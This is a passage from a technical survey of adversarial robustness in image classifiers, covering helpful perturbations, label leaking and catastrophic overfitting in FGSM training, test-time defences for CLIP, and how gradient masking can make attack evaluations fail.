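This is about seven times the typical sum, so accuracy rises from 50% to almost 100%. Subtracting the same perturbation would lower it to almost zero. The gain depends on the classifier's sensitivity, measured by Σ|wᵢ|, and on the label y, which sets the direction, but hardly at all on the photograph's content.

A perturbation can therefore produce a near-perfect gain without removing anything harmful from the input. Photographs may still contain patterns that mislead a trained network, and a helpful perturbation might work partly by weakening them. But since an untrained network can gain 91 points, a large gain on a trained network is not evidence that the perturbation weakened such patterns.

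### Hypocritical risk

To measure how easily a model's mistakes can be covered up, Tao and colleagues define hypocritical risk as the share of inputs for which some perturbation within the budget produces the correct prediction. This includes inputs that the model already gets right, so they consider the risk on misclassified inputs more informative:

$$\Pr\left[\,f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for some } \|\delta\|\le\epsilon \;\middle|\; f(x)\neq y\,\right]$$

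PGD may miss a correction that exists, so the measured share is a lower bound. The table gives results for ResNet-18 at 8/255. The last column follows from the two accuracies.

| Dataset and training | Unmodified images | Helpfully perturbed images | Share of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.38% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (PGD) | 84.08% | 96.92% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (TRADES) | 81.05% | 95.17% | 75% |
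| Tiny ImageNet, ordinary | 64.03% | 100% | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial (PGD) | 47.23% | 71.95% | 47% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial (TRADES) | 47.86% | 75.04% | 52% |

Adversarial training lowers the share of errors that a perturbation can correct, but it also causes more errors. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network misclassifies 5.62% of images, so no perturbation can raise its accuracy by more than 5.62 points. The PGD-trained network misclassifies 15.92%, and helpful perturbations raise its accuracy by 12.84 points. An adversarially trained model can therefore gain more accuracy from helpful perturbations than an ordinary one.

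Tao and colleagues also designed a training method, THRM, that penalises changes in a network's output under helpful perturbations. When THRM was used at its strongest setting on CIFAR-10, PGD could still correct 46% of the errors, and clean accuracy fell to 73.65%. With the strongest TRADES setting, PGD could correct 39%, and clean accuracy was 65.82%.

One of their comparisons suggests that a photograph's content does matter for adversarially trained networks. They perturbed misclassified images towards the true label and, separately, towards each fixed class. The true label was much easier to reach, especially on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The network had presumably detected some evidence for the right class in these images, so a small perturbation was enough to correct the error. Such an error could be explained by weak evidence for the right class, without any harmful pattern in the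 image.

### Adding evidence instead of removing noise

For a simple enough classifier, we can write down what a helpful perturbation does. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, use a variant of the earlier model by Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and many weak ones of mean ηy. The best helpful perturbation adds εy to every feature. This changes the weak features' mean from ηy to (η + ε)y but leaves the random variation in each feature unchanged.

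With the earlier values of 0.03 for η and 0.06 for ε, the perturbation triples the mean of each weak feature. It would shift the means of pure noise features by the same amount. A classifier that averages 10,000 such noise features, each with mean zero and standard deviation 1, is right half the time. After the perturbation, each feature has a mean of 0.06y, and the classifier is wrong on about one in a billion inputs.

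The same paper shows that training on helpfully perturbed images can undermine adversarial training. In its model, the helpful perturbation reinforces the non-robust features that a defence is supposed to suppress. During training, an adversary with budget ε can cancel the added εy but not the original ηy, so every weak feature still predicts the label. The best linear classifier for this data relies on all of these features and is as vulnerable as one trained normally.

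Experiments on photographs also fit the idea of added evidence. In *Amicable Aid*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) ran the reversed attack for 100 steps on three networks each for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. With a budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy rose to 100% on all six networks, from between 68.89% and 78.79% on clean images. Raising the budget to 10 made the images unrecognisable to people, but accuracy on ImageNet was still above the clean level, at 77.59% instead of 71.59% for VGG16 and 91.53% instead of 71.87% for MobileNetV2. Clearer original content therefore can't explain the improvement.

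Each of those perturbations was computed for one image and its label. Kim, Choi and colleagues also looked for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that helps the classifier correctly label many images of different classes. Because every image gets the same pattern, the pattern can't encode which label belongs to which image, so it is closer to the idea of cancelling a defect that many photographs share. Such patterns were hard to find for an ordinary network but easier for one trained on images with added noise. The researchers tested each pattern on the same images they had used to compute it, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would help on new photographs.

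Salman and colleagues wanted to make objects easier for models to recognise, since someone who builds a drone's landing pad can choose its surface as well as the software that recognises it. For each class, they optimised a patch to lower a ResNet-50's loss when placed on training images at random positions and angles. A patch covering 5% of an ImageNet picture raised accuracy by 26.3%. This is probably a relative increase, from about 76% to 96%, because 26.3 percentage points would take a standard ResNet-50 past 100%. On artificially corrupted images, the average gain was 31.7 points.

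Every tiger picture gets the same "tiger" patch, so the patch can't be repairing defects particular to one photograph. It covers part of the picture and adds a signal for the class. This is legitimate for a landing pad, because the builder knows what the object is, but a defence has to handle photographs whose class is unknown.

### Helping without the true label

A defence can replace the true label with the classifier's own prediction. *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (2021) does this with a layer that perturbs each input before classification:

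$$\gamma = \underset{\zeta}{\arg\min}\; L\left(x+\zeta,\,\hat y(x)\right)$$

where ŷ(x) is the predicted label. If the prediction is right, the layer computes a hypocritical perturbation. If it is wrong, the layer strengthens the wrong answer. Confidence rises in both cases, but the prediction should stay the same.

*Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (Yeh, Yu and Lu, 2025) quotes results for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier with and without this layer. Clean accuracy was 88.25% in both cases, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 60.05% to 79.21% with the layer. If the layer doesn't change predictions, it can't correct a given attacked image, so the 19-point gain would have to come from making the attack less effective.

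Yeh and colleagues tested both kinds of help. They first moved CIFAR-10 images along the "opposite adversarial path" by taking reversed PGD steps with the true label, then classified them with an undefended ResNet-18.

| Reversed steps | Attacked images | Unattacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18% | 95.16% |
| 1 | 6.18% | 89.94% |
| 3 | 83.64% | 98.56% |
| 5 | 96.78% | 99.63% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

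After five steps, accuracy on attacked images is already above the clean baseline of 95.16%, because the procedure used the correct labels to decide how to change each image. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the attacked scores that the procedure removed errors that were in the natural images.

To build a usable defence, they trained a purifier, a network that edits an image before classification. The purifier was trained to turn attacked images into versions a few reversed steps beyond the clean originals. Training used true labels, but at test time the purifier receives only the image. The table gives clean accuracy for three classifiers. At zero steps, the training target was the clean original.

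| Reversed steps in the training target | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.57% | 89.00% | 88.38% |
| 1 | 90.71% | 91.66% | 89.26% |
| 3 | 89.53% | 90.23% | 87.78% |
| 7 | 89.33% | 89.58% | 88.42% |

Training the purifier to aim one step further improved clean accuracy by 0.9 to 2.7 points over the ordinary purifier. The WideResNet scored 94.78% without any purifier, and the change recovered only about half of the accuracy it had lost to purification.

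The paper also reports 100% clean accuracy for a more elaborate version of the defence, higher than the undefended model's 94.78%. The 100% figure probably comes from only 64 images, since the other percentages in the same comparison all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 64. The same version averaged 92.08% on 15 subsets of 200 images.

### Test-time perturbations for CLIP

Recent defences for CLIP also perturb images at test time without knowing their labels. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, found that a little random noise moves CLIP's internal representation of an attacked image unusually little. Their "counterattack" therefore adds noise first and measures the shift. If the shift is large, the defence keeps the noisy image and stops. Otherwise it runs PGD to push the representation as far as possible from where it started. Su and Balogh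 point out that this objective doesn't include restoring the image's original meaning.

Xing and colleagues compared this method with others on 16 datasets, under an attacker who knew CLIP's weights but not the defence.

| Perturbation added at test time | Unmodified images | PGD at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.51% | 2.70% |
| Random noise | 61.61% | 3.86% |
| Towards CLIP's top prediction | 57.35% | 12.01% |
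| Higher loss on all classes | 56.62% | 13.81% |
| Counterattack | 59.75% | 39.17% |

The three methods that optimise a perturbation all lowered average clean accuracy. In theory, moving an image towards its top prediction shouldn't change that prediction, but the method took only two steps within a budget of 4/255, and such coarse steps may have moved some images into another class.

On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, the counterattack raised clean accuracy from 42.59% to 53.24%. Random noise alone gave the same 53.24%, so the defence had evidently stopped after adding noise, and the PGD step contributed nothing. The gain therefore came from a change that uses neither the label nor a gradient. Noise might mask fine patterns that mislead CLIP on satellite images, or it might shift the balance between classes that CLIP tends to favour. The accuracies alone can't distinguish these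 explanations. On the other 15 datasets, random noise lowered clean accuracy by about 0.6 points on average.

Later evaluations are less favourable to the counterattack. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) tested it at 4/255. Clean accuracy fell from 63.9% to 40.9%, and accuracy was 2.7% under PGD and 0.3% under AutoAttack. The paper's own defence kept clean accuracy at 62.5%, slightly below undefended CLIP. In *Beyond False Stability* (2026), stronger random noise substantially improved accuracy on attacked images but gradually reduced clean accuracy. Adding noise only to images whose representations looked unstable recovered some of that loss.

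*Noise is an Efficient Learner for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a helpful perturbation that needs no labels. It adds a noise pattern to several altered copies of the test image, then adjusts the pattern until the model is confident and represents the copies similarly. The model can meet both goals while giving a wrong answer, so any improvement depends on confidence and consistency being reliable signs of a correct one.

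### Do helpful perturbations transfer?

If a perturbation computed on one model also corrected errors in another model trained independently, it would probably contain patterns that both had learned from the data. The random linear classifier is a baseline without shared features. A second classifier with its own random weights has a typical sum of about 14, and a perturbation made for the first shifts that sum by only about 1.7. For a given pair of classifiers, the shift is as likely to reduce accuracy as to improve it.

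Tao and colleagues left to future work the question of whether hypocritical perturbations transfer between models. Results for ordinary targeted attacks suggest that transfer may be limited. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, argue that earlier methods transfer poorly because they rely on class boundaries that differ between models. Their method trains a generator to make perturbed images resemble the target class as a whole. With VGG19 as the source model, it made a WideResNet classify 32.63% of ImageNet validation images as the target class. The true label may be an easier target, since a misclassified photograph usually contains some evidence for it.

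The purifier of Yeh and colleagues offers some indirect evidence that the helpful direction wasn't entirely specific to the network used to compute it. They computed the purifier's training targets on a ResNet-18, and it also improved on the ordinary purifier with a WideResNet and a VGG16. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, helpful perturbations added to training images also affected the networks that later trained on them. These perturbations worked best when they came from a slightly robust network, which matches what Springer and colleagues found for targeted attacks.

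Even perfect transfer between classifiers would not show whether a perturbation had added helpful features or removed misleading ones. Adding a faint pattern of dog fur to a photograph of a dog would make many classifiers more confident in the correct label, even if nothing in the original photograph had misled them.

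## Models trained on one-step attacks

Adversarial training with FGSM sometimes produces a network that is more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. The attack then acts as a hypocritical perturbation, although it was not designed to help the network. This is the best-known version of the anomaly. Researchers have traced the extra accuracy by changing the attack, the training data and individual channels of the network.

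### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained the image classifier Inception v3 on ImageNet, replacing 16 of the 32 images in every training batch with attacked versions. They trained one network on FGSM examples computed with the true label. They trained another on a one-step attack that ignores the true label and moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. They tested each network on 50,000 validation images, using the attack it had trained on.

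| Attack in training and testing | Unmodified images | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

At 8/255, FGSM raised the first network's accuracy by 12.1 points, so it must have corrected more than half of the network's errors on clean images. Kurakin and colleagues call this effect label leaking. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network classifies an attacked image correctly when the attack used the true label, but incorrectly when it didn't. The true label helps determine which pixels FGSM brightens and which it darkens. Because the attack takes only one step, the resulting pattern is regular enough for a network to learn to recognise the label from it.

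The network has to learn this during training. Kurakin and colleagues also tested several networks, each trained for 90,000 steps, on FGSM examples computed with the true label. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the FGSM-trained network scored 85.3%. The network trained on the least-likely-class attack scored 76.2%, almost the same as its 76.3% on clean images.

In the same comparison, the undefended network scored 76.8% on clean images and the FGSM-trained one 74.9%. The 8.5-point gain over the undefended clean baseline therefore combines a 10.4-point gain from the change of inputs with a 1.9-point loss from the defence's effect on clean images. If the training had made the network ignore something harmful in ordinary photographs, we would expect it to have raised accuracy on clean images.

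Kurakin and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label or when it took many small steps. They suggest that the output of a many-step attack is harder to recognise because it is more varied. Their detailed figures for such attacks come from the network trained on the least-likely-class attack. When the many-step attack used the true label, that network's accuracy was 23.2% to 30.0%, slightly below an undefended network's 25.9% to 31.4%. They advise evaluators to replace the true label in FGSM with the network's own prediction.

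Labels can also leak without raising overall accuracy. The team rechecked an older FGSM-trained classifier of handwritten digits and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at a budget of 0.3. Nobody had noticed the leak before, and accuracy had still fallen because the attack caused more errors than it corrected.

### How a full step can help when a small one harms

FGSM can lower the loss of the network it attacks because the gradient accurately predicts changes in the loss only very close to the clean image, while FGSM moves the image the full distance ε.

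A small example shows what can happen. Let the classes be +1 and −1, and let the network predict the sign of a score s. The visible content of the image contributes e to the score. The network also responds to a fine pattern that is absent from clean images and whose strength t can range from −1 to +1 within the budget:

$$s = e + 5t - 20t^3$$

For a clean image, t is 0 and the score is e. Near zero, lowering t lowers the score, so FGSM sets t to −1 for an image of class +1. That adds 15 to the score and makes the correct answer much more likely. For an image of class −1, FGSM sets t to +1, which subtracts 15 and also makes the correct answer more likely. An attack that takes small steps stops at a t of about −0.29 for class +1 or +0.29 for class −1, where the pattern moves the score 0.96 away from the correct class.

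If e lies between −0.9 and +0.9 for every image, this network classifies every FGSM example correctly and every example from the small-step attack incorrectly. Its clean accuracy depends only on e and could take any value. If FGSM uses the predicted label instead of the true one, the 15 points go to the predicted class, so accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy.

The slope of the score in this example is positive at the clean image and negative at the end of the full step. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports something similar in trained networks, where gradients at clean and attacked images became slightly negatively correlated over a range of small budgets. The paper proposes this as a cause of label leaking. It also reports accuracy gains when the attack didn't use the true label. Such an attack can't add information about the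 label, so perhaps the gains arose because the networks had adapted better to perturbed images than to clean ones.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, used the one-step attack FGSM to speed up adversarial training, which is several times slower with PGD because PGD computes a gradient at every step. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 using only attacked images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

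Early in training, the network becomes moderately robust to both FGSM and PGD. Then, within a couple of passes through the data, accuracy under PGD falls to 0%, even on the training images, while the network keeps improving on the FGSM examples. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting. Small details of the training attack can affect whether it happens, as the table shows. The PGD test used 50 steps and ten random starting points.

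| Start of the FGSM step in training | Step size | Unmodified images | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Clean image, training stopped before the collapse | 8/255 | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random point within the budget | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point within the budget | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point within the budget | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

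Clean accuracy is almost the same whether accuracy under PGD is 0% or 44%, so it can't be used to detect vulnerability to PGD. He, Li and colleagues (2023) also report accuracy under FGSM for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the same budget in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*.

| | Unmodified images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the collapse | 75.2% | 50.0% | 41.5% |
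| After the collapse | 75.9% | 99.3% | 0.1% |

After the collapse, the network's accuracy under FGSM is 23.4 points above its clean accuracy, but PGD shows that its robust accuracy is at most 0.1%. An evaluator who ran only FGSM would wrongly think the network was almost perfectly robust.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) followed the collapse more closely by saving a network's weights every 100 batches. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, so adding a few steps to an attack doesn't guarantee that it exposes the failure. Clean accuracy rose as the network lost its robustness, so the rise isn't a sign of a successful defence. The 80% was also still well below the roughly 94% that ordinary training achieves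 on CIFAR-10.

Wong and colleagues suspected that FGSM's perturbations are too uniform. If FGSM starts from the clean image, it changes each colour value by exactly +ε or −ε, or leaves it alone, so the network never trains on values in between. PGD did find more of these in-between perturbations on collapsed networks. But uniformity can't be the whole cause, because later researchers forced PGD's training perturbations to the same extreme values and saw no collapse, as Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) point out in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*. Many-step training attacks also produced the collapse when He and colleagues used large steps, of 12/255 or more within a budget of 16/255.

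### What the collapsed network recognises

He and colleagues tested directly whether a collapsed network recognises the label used to compute a perturbation. They gave each photograph a random label and ran FGSM as if that label were correct:

$$x_{random} = x + \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(x,\,y_{random})\right)$$

They then counted how often the network predicted the random label. If the perturbation had no effect, the prediction would match that label about 10% of the time, and a working attack would lower that rate. After the collapse, the rate rose above 90% for a network trained and tested at 16/255 and reached about 40% at 8/255. The predictions therefore depended almost entirely on the perturbation at 16/255, but still depended partly on the photograph at 8/255.

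When the researchers gradually increased the size of the perturbation, small perturbations made the network misclassify the input, while those close to full size made it predict the label used in the attack, whether that label was right or wrong. The two-class example above behaves the same way.

He et al. also traced the gain on attacked images to one channel in the first layer of their ResNet-18. That layer has 64 channels, each of which responds to a different local pattern. When they removed the channel whose output varied most across images, accuracy under FGSM fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by only 0.4 points. In a network that hadn't collapsed, removing the corresponding channel lowered FGSM accuracy by 2.6 points. The channel therefore contributed almost nothing to accuracy on natural images, so we can't expect the gain on attacked images to carry over to them.

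In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker trains into a network and later activates with a chosen pattern. They averaged the FGSM perturbation directions for each class and added a training penalty for perturbations close to their class average. This prevented the collapse for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 0% to 33.99%, while accuracy under FGSM fell from 76.62% to 44.15%.

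This result supports the idea that perturbations within each class share a pattern, but the pattern varies from image to image. Zhao and colleagues also found that perturbations within a class were less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training.

Pan instead describes the collapsed state as one in which the training attack no longer does anything, so the network in effect trains on clean images. That can't explain He and colleagues' network, whose accuracy rose from 75.9% on clean images to 99.3% under attack. It better fits Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which scored 80.80% on clean images and 76.62% under FGSM before they added the penalty. A collapsed network therefore doesn't always score higher under attack.

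### Causing the collapse by adding features

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues asked whether features in the training images can cause the collapse. To test this, they added a known feature to each image:

$$\tilde x = x + \beta\, v(y)$$

Here v(y) is a pattern of +1 and −1 values for class y, and β is its strength. The patterns are broad, low-frequency shapes and predict the label perfectly. The team added them to CIFAR-10, trained networks with FGSM, and measured accuracy under a strong PGD attack.

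At budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, training on the original images caused no collapse. With the added patterns, the outcome depended on how β compared with the budget ε:

- When β was much smaller than ε, the patterns made little difference.
- When β was much larger than ε, the network was highly robust, because an attack within the budget couldn't hide the pattern.
- When β was close to ε, training collapsed and accuracy under PGD fell to zero.

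The researchers also tested the networks on the original images and on images with the patterns of the wrong classes, using β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255. An ordinarily trained network relied only on the added patterns, so its accuracy was almost perfect with the right patterns and close to zero with the wrong ones. A PGD-trained network used both the patterns and the images themselves. The FGSM-trained network also used both until the collapse, at around the eighth pass through the data, when it lost accuracy on the original images and began to rely on the patterns alone.

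Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues explain the collapse by noting that the added pattern is enough for clean accuracy but not for robustness, so the network must combine it with harder features of the photograph. This makes the loss more curved, so its gradient changes faster as the image changes. FGSM relies on the gradient staying roughly constant over the step, so it eventually stops finding harmful perturbations. Nothing then forces the network to keep the harder features, and it goes back to the added pattern. By the end, the curvature of the FGSM-trained network was about 100 times that of the PGD-trained one.

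A control experiment supports this account. The team removed everything in each photograph that overlapped with the added patterns, so that the two no longer interfered. Curvature then stayed low, and none of the previously tested combinations of β and ε caused a collapse.

### What the added features show about natural ones

The experiment shows that a feature in the data can cause the collapse, since the researchers changed only the images. They repeated the experiment on other datasets, including CIFAR-100 and a 100-class version of ImageNet. They argue that features are the most likely cause of the collapse on ordinary images too, though the evidence for this is less direct. Curvature also rises sharply when a network collapses on unaltered CIFAR-10, but this could happen for other reasons.

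They did make one test on natural features, by filtering the fine, high-frequency detail out of CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Trained with FGSM at 8/255 | Trained with PGD at 8/255 | Trained with FGSM at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, not attacked | 85.6% | 80.9% | 76.3% |
| Original, attacked with PGD | 0.0% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| Filtered, not attacked | 81.1% | 80.3% | 78.6% |
| Filtered, attacked with PGD | 47.0% | 49.7% | 0.0% |

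Filtering prevented the collapse at 8/255 but not at 16/255, so fine detail contributes to the collapse in some conditions. Filtering also slightly lowered the clean accuracy of the PGD-trained network, so there is no sign that this detail caused errors.

The added feature predicts the label perfectly, and when β was larger than ε, networks that used it were 100% accurate on unattacked images that contained it. A defence that removed it from those images would remove useful evidence, so the feature is also not an example of the harmful noise that the inference from attacked scores requires.

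Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues use "non-robust" to mean that the feature isn't enough, on its own, to classify images correctly under attack. With β at 8/255 and ε at 6/255, an attack can weaken the pattern but can't reverse it. In a simple linear version of the problem, the feature would therefore keep a small positive correlation with the label and count as weakly robust under Ilyas and colleagues' definition.

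### Shortcut or drift?

Recent studies support the view that the network abandons what it had learned about the images. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has lost almost all the learned features that several classes share. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that before the collapse, the attack lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it, so the perturbations on those images are in effect hypocritical. A penalty that discourages this effect prevents the collapse.

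Pan disputes that an incentive causes the collapse. He compared a network's current weights with a running average of its recent weights, which stayed robust during the collapse. Moving from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the accuracy under PGD. The collapsed network wasn't better at its training task, so Pan concludes that the weights drift toward collapse because doing so barely affects the training loss.

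If Pan is right, the collapse on ordinary CIFAR-10 doesn't require an easy feature that draws the network away from harder ones. But drift alone doesn't explain why added patterns cause a collapse only when they overlap with the photographs. The data may still determine how easily a network drifts into the collapsed state.

### A gain that comes from noise

One of Zhao and colleagues' networks shows that not every gain in these experiments comes from the label. They trained this network, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-100 with a version of FGSM that adds random noise to the image before taking the gradient step.

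| Test images | After the collapse | With the penalty that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 39.40% | 48.70% |
| Random noise only | 52.36% | 48.71% |
| Noise and FGSM step | 47.41% | 22.58% |
| Ten-step PGD | 0.00% | 16.57% |

The collapsed network scored 8 points higher under FGSM than on clean images. Noise alone raised its accuracy by 13 points, and the step that uses the label then lowered it by 5. The network may have done badly on clean images because it had trained only on perturbed ones. This explanation is simpler than supposing that noise hides something in the photographs that misleads the network. Results from the network that didn't collapse support it, since that network scored 9 points higher than the collapsed one on the same clean photographs and gained nothing from noise.

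The evidence that the gain comes from the attack is much stronger for He and colleagues' network. Changing the label used in the attack changed the predictions, removing one channel eliminated the gain without affecting clean accuracy, and PGD reduced accuracy almost to zero. The inference from attacked scores fails here because the network gained accuracy by using information that FGSM had added.

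## When a defence makes the attack fail

The networks trained with FGSM gained accuracy because the attack added something they could use. Accuracy under attack can also be high because the attack did very little. An attack searches for a harmful perturbation and may find none. The model is robust if none exists within the budget, but not if the search missed one.

If a model's gradient is zero at every image, each PGD step is α·sgn(0) = 0, so the image never changes and D equals B. If the attack starts from a random point, D is the model's accuracy on slightly noisy images. This failure can't raise D far above B unless the noise happens to help the model, but D may still exceed another baseline that is lower than B. If the gradient points the wrong way, the attack can correct some of the model's errors, so D may exceed B by more.

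### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

Gradient masking became a central concern after *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers proposing them all claimed security against attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that results from a defence's design. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, under the conditions set in each defence's paper. The attacks did not reduce the accuracy of the other two, PGD adversarial training and a related method, below what their papers claimed.

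Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence can obscure the gradient. One is through shattered gradients, which are missing or incorrect, often because part of the defence isn't differentiable. For example, a defence may round each colour value to one of a few levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. A larger change within the budget can still move the pixel to another level and alter the prediction.

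Numerical error can shatter gradients by accident. For the usual classification loss, the derivative with respect to the true class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that class. In a two-class model, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1 once the true class's score leads by about 17, so the gradient becomes zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in two networks trained on voting data and traced them to numerical instability, as the models often gave one class a probability of exactly 1.

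A defence that uses fresh random numbers on every run has stochastic gradients, so a careful attacker averages the gradient over many runs. To test a diffusion-based defence, *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses 200 PGD steps with this averaging. It cites earlier work that found this combination more effective than AutoAttack against adaptive diffusion defences.

Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence passes an image through many successive computations, because the chain rule multiplies their derivatives. If each of 50 steps shrinks the gradient to a tenth, the final gradient is 10⁻⁵⁰ times the original, which 32-bit arithmetic usually rounds to zero. If each step multiplies the gradient by ten, it becomes too large to represent.

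### Checks on the attack

Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that can reveal a failed attack. These checks compare attacks when we already know which should be stronger against any model. If the weaker attack does better, the stronger one must have missed adversarial examples that exist.

One check is to increase the perturbation budget, which shouldn't raise accuracy under attack. Accuracy did rise for Kurakin and colleagues' FGSM-trained network, so FGSM was missing harmful perturbations. Clean accuracy is accuracy at a budget of zero, so a deterministic model that scores higher under attack than on the same clean images also fails this check.

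An attack with no limit on perturbation size should reduce accuracy to zero, since it could replace the image with one from another class. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, still allows an attack to turn every image the same plain grey. No classifier can do better than guessing on identical images, so an attack that leaves accuracy well above chance at this limit has failed to find a perturbation that requires no knowledge of the model.

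A many-step attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, because it could reach the same perturbation. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck. Similarly, random noise shouldn't find errors that a gradient attack misses. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image, which tests the attack without relying on gradients.

The same reasoning applies to black-box attacks, which use only a model's outputs. An attacker with full access can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if a black-box attack succeeds more often than a full-access one, the model is probably masking its gradients.

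Passing these checks doesn't prove that an attack is strong. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and warn that a completely ineffective defence might satisfy every item.

### Six ways an attack can fail

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) turns such advice into automatic tests. It identifies six failures and gives a warning sign for each.

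| Failure | What happens | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | The attack can't compute a usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the calculation returns an error |
| Stochastic gradients | Randomness or a very uneven loss makes the gradient misleading | The loss changes sharply when the input barely moves |
| Implementation errors | The attack finds a harmful perturbation but returns a different one | An earlier step succeeded although the final result fails |
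| Non-converging attack | The attack uses too few steps or a poor step size | The loss is still improving when the attack stops |
| Non-adaptive attack | The attack targets a substitute that leaves out part of the defence | The perturbation fools the substitute but not the defended model |
| Unreachable misclassification | The search gets stuck where no harmful perturbation is nearby | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget |

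The implementation error can produce accuracy gains under attack. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four widely used software libraries returned the last image the attack had reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. Suppose a model misclassifies a clean image and the attack accidentally moves it into the correct class. The evaluator counts a correct prediction if the attack returns the last image, but an error if it returns the most harmful image found, including the unmodified one.

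The researchers re-evaluated seven published defences on 100 test images each and corrected the failures they found. The JPEG defence also had a component that alters the model's output probabilities.

| Defence | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the corrected attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 0% |
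| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial inputs | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 3% |

Defensive distillation trains a network to give extremely confident outputs, which makes its gradients numerically unstable. When attacked with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, the distilled network classified 99% of images correctly under one loss function and 0% under another. The model and images were the same, so the 99% can't be its robust accuracy.

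For comparison, Pintor and colleagues ran the tests on an undefended network, which had 0% accuracy under PGD, and an adversarially trained one, which had 48%. They found no warning signs for either. An adversarially trained network can therefore classify about half its test images correctly under an attack that shows none of the six known failures.

### A front end that hardly changes the image

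*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) describes a defence that appeared very robust even though it hardly changed its inputs. The researchers froze the weights of trained image classifiers and put a small denoising network in front of each one. This network has a skip connection, which carries the input image past the network's layers and combines it with their output.

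They trained only the front end, using PGD examples and a learning rate of about one millionth, for at most one pass through the data. The front end's output stayed close to its input. Every part of the combined model is differentiable, and skip connections normally help gradients pass through, so there was no obvious reason to expect gradient masking.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with the front end scored 91% on clean images and 88% under standard PGD, while the classifier alone scored 0% under PGD. AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered the defended model's accuracy only to 75%. But its black-box attack, Square, reduced it to 1%, and an adaptive attack that worked around the front end reduced it to 0%.

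Boytsov and colleagues then combined three such models into an ensemble that picks one at random for every prediction or gradient calculation. The table gives results for ResNet-18 ensembles at a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset and ensemble | Unmodified images | Standard PGD | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no front ends | 92% | 2% | – | – |
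| CIFAR-10, with front ends | 91% | 89% | 70% | 3% |
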